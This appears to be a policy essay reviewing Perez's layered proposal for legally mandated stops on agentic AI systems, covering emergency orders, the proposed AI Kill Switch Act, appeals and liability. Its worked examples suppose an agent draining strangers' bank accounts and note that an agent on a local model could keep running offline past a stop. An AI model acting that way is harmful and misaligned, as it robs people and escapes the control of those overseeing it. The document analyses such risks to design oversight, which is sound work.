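Perez argues that the law should not rely on a single kill switch. His proposal has two layers. The first would reduce the risk that nobody can stop a dangerous system:

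- The parties at each site where someone could halt an agentic system would have a duty to keep a working stop there.
- A public authority could order infrastructure companies to interrupt a system in an emergency.
- Regulators and independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to the evidence they need to decide on a stop.

The second layer prepares for stops that fail, arrive late or reach only part of a system. It includes backup channels and measures to contain and repair the damage.

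Suppose an OpenClaw agent on a rented machine starts emptying strangers' bank accounts. The first layer would require the model provider to be able to refuse requests from that agent's account alone, and the cloud company to be able to suspend that one machine. If the operator didn't answer, the authority could order either company to act.

Having several stops makes it less likely that all of them fail. If four parties could each halt the agent alone, and each independently failed to act 30% of the time, all four would fail only 0.8% of the time (0.3⁴). But an attacker or a careless official can misuse any of the stops. If each had a 1% chance of wrongly halting the agent in a given year, the chance that at least one did so that year would be about 4%. Perez wants the law to weigh the risk of stopping too much alongside the risk of stopping too little.

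The proposal is weakest when an agent runs a local model on its operator's own computer. The duty to keep a working stop would then fall mainly on the operator, who may be the attacker. An emergency order could disconnect the household from the internet, but the agent could keep running offline.

A regulator's order is much easier to carry out when one company controls the software. In 2023 the US safety regulator had Tesla recall about two million cars over their Autosteer feature. Tesla did this with a software update that added warnings and restrictions, and the cars stayed on the road. OpenClaw's developers can't force an update on its users.

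### Operators abroad and conflicting orders

An emergency order works best against a company that has staff, property or customers in the country that issues it. A foreign operator with none of these can ignore the order, so the authority has to act on something the operator needs.

Aviation regulators routinely order stops within their own jurisdictions. In March 2019 China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on the 11th, Europe's regulator on the 12th and the United States on the 13th. The American order applied to US operators and to anyone flying the model in US airspace. No world authority was needed, because each country could close its own airspace to the plane. A country could similarly order local cloud companies to suspend a foreign operator's machines. But that order would be easier to evade than a ban on a recognisable aircraft, because the operator could rent new machines under another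 name, perhaps in a country whose government doesn't object.

Two authorities may also give incompatible orders. Suppose an American agency orders a cloud company to halt an agent and preserve its memory as evidence, while a European privacy regulator orders the company to delete the patient records in that memory. The company could suspend the agent and block access to its memory until the authorities agree. This would violate the European order in the meantime, but deleting the records would make it impossible to comply with the American one.

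A default response helps when an order is unclear. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book required drivers who heard a warning charge explode but saw no further signal to treat the lack of one as a danger signal. An agent's operator could likewise pause payments and messages until someone clarified the order, while leaving any cooling or medical equipment running.

Conflicts can also arise within one country. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft would override state AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast, the Frontier Act would originally have barred states from adding certain duties for developers, but one of its sponsors proposed in November to keep more protective state laws.

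### What if the order is wrong?

After the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster in 2010, the US Department of the Interior ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A court blocked the order because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect. The court held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed the contempt finding because the original ruling had covered only the first order. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Perez takes the case as evidence that the costs of a stop can outlast the stop. The case also suggests that a court should be able to review a repeated order quickly, because otherwise an agency could keep a rejected stop going by reissuing it.

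Existing powers differ in who must approve a stop and how long it lasts.

| Power in US law | Who can order the stop | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Danger in a workplace | A court, at the labor secretary's request | When the court decides |
| Pollution emergency under the Clean Air Act | The environmental regulator, if a lawsuit is impracticable | After up to 60 days |
| Grounding an aircraft model | The aviation regulator | On proof of repair |
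| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | The Secretary of Homeland Security | No limit in the bill |

A fixed time limit seems better for an order that affects everyone who uses a model, because most of those people have done nothing wrong and the authority should have to justify each extension. For a single compromised agent, proof of repair is still the better condition for lifting the order.

Under the Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. No answer would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision. A request to reconsider would not pause the order. That makes sense during an outbreak, when a day's delay could defeat the order's purpose, but a mistaken order could easily last a week before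 anyone outside the department had looked at it.

Only the company could use these appeals. If an operator's agent stopped working because the Secretary had misidentified a pattern of use, the operator would get a notice, if practicable, but could not appeal under the bill. The company might not bother to appeal for one small customer. A stop shared by many providers could require a separate appeal to each, as shared hash lists do. Every order should therefore include a reference number, a reason and an expiry date, and the authority should send any reversal to everyone who received the original order.

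Liability affects whether companies act before they receive an order. Suppose a provider thinks there is a 30% chance that an agent is about to steal $1 million from strangers, and that wrongly stopping it would cost its owner $50,000. Stopping the agent prevents an expected loss of $300,000 and causes an expected loss of $35,000, so it is the better choice. But if the provider must compensate customers for mistaken stops and owes the strangers nothing, it saves an average of $35,000 by leaving the agent alone.

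Complete immunity would remove that incentive, but it would also let a provider cut off customers carelessly or get rid of a competitor's agents. A narrower rule could shield a provider from liability for short stops that it makes in good faith and records, but hold it liable if it ignores a credible warning or keeps an agent offline after learning of a mistake. When a government order turns out to be wrong, the government is the natural party to pay, since the company had no choice. The Kill Switch Act does not provide for compensation.
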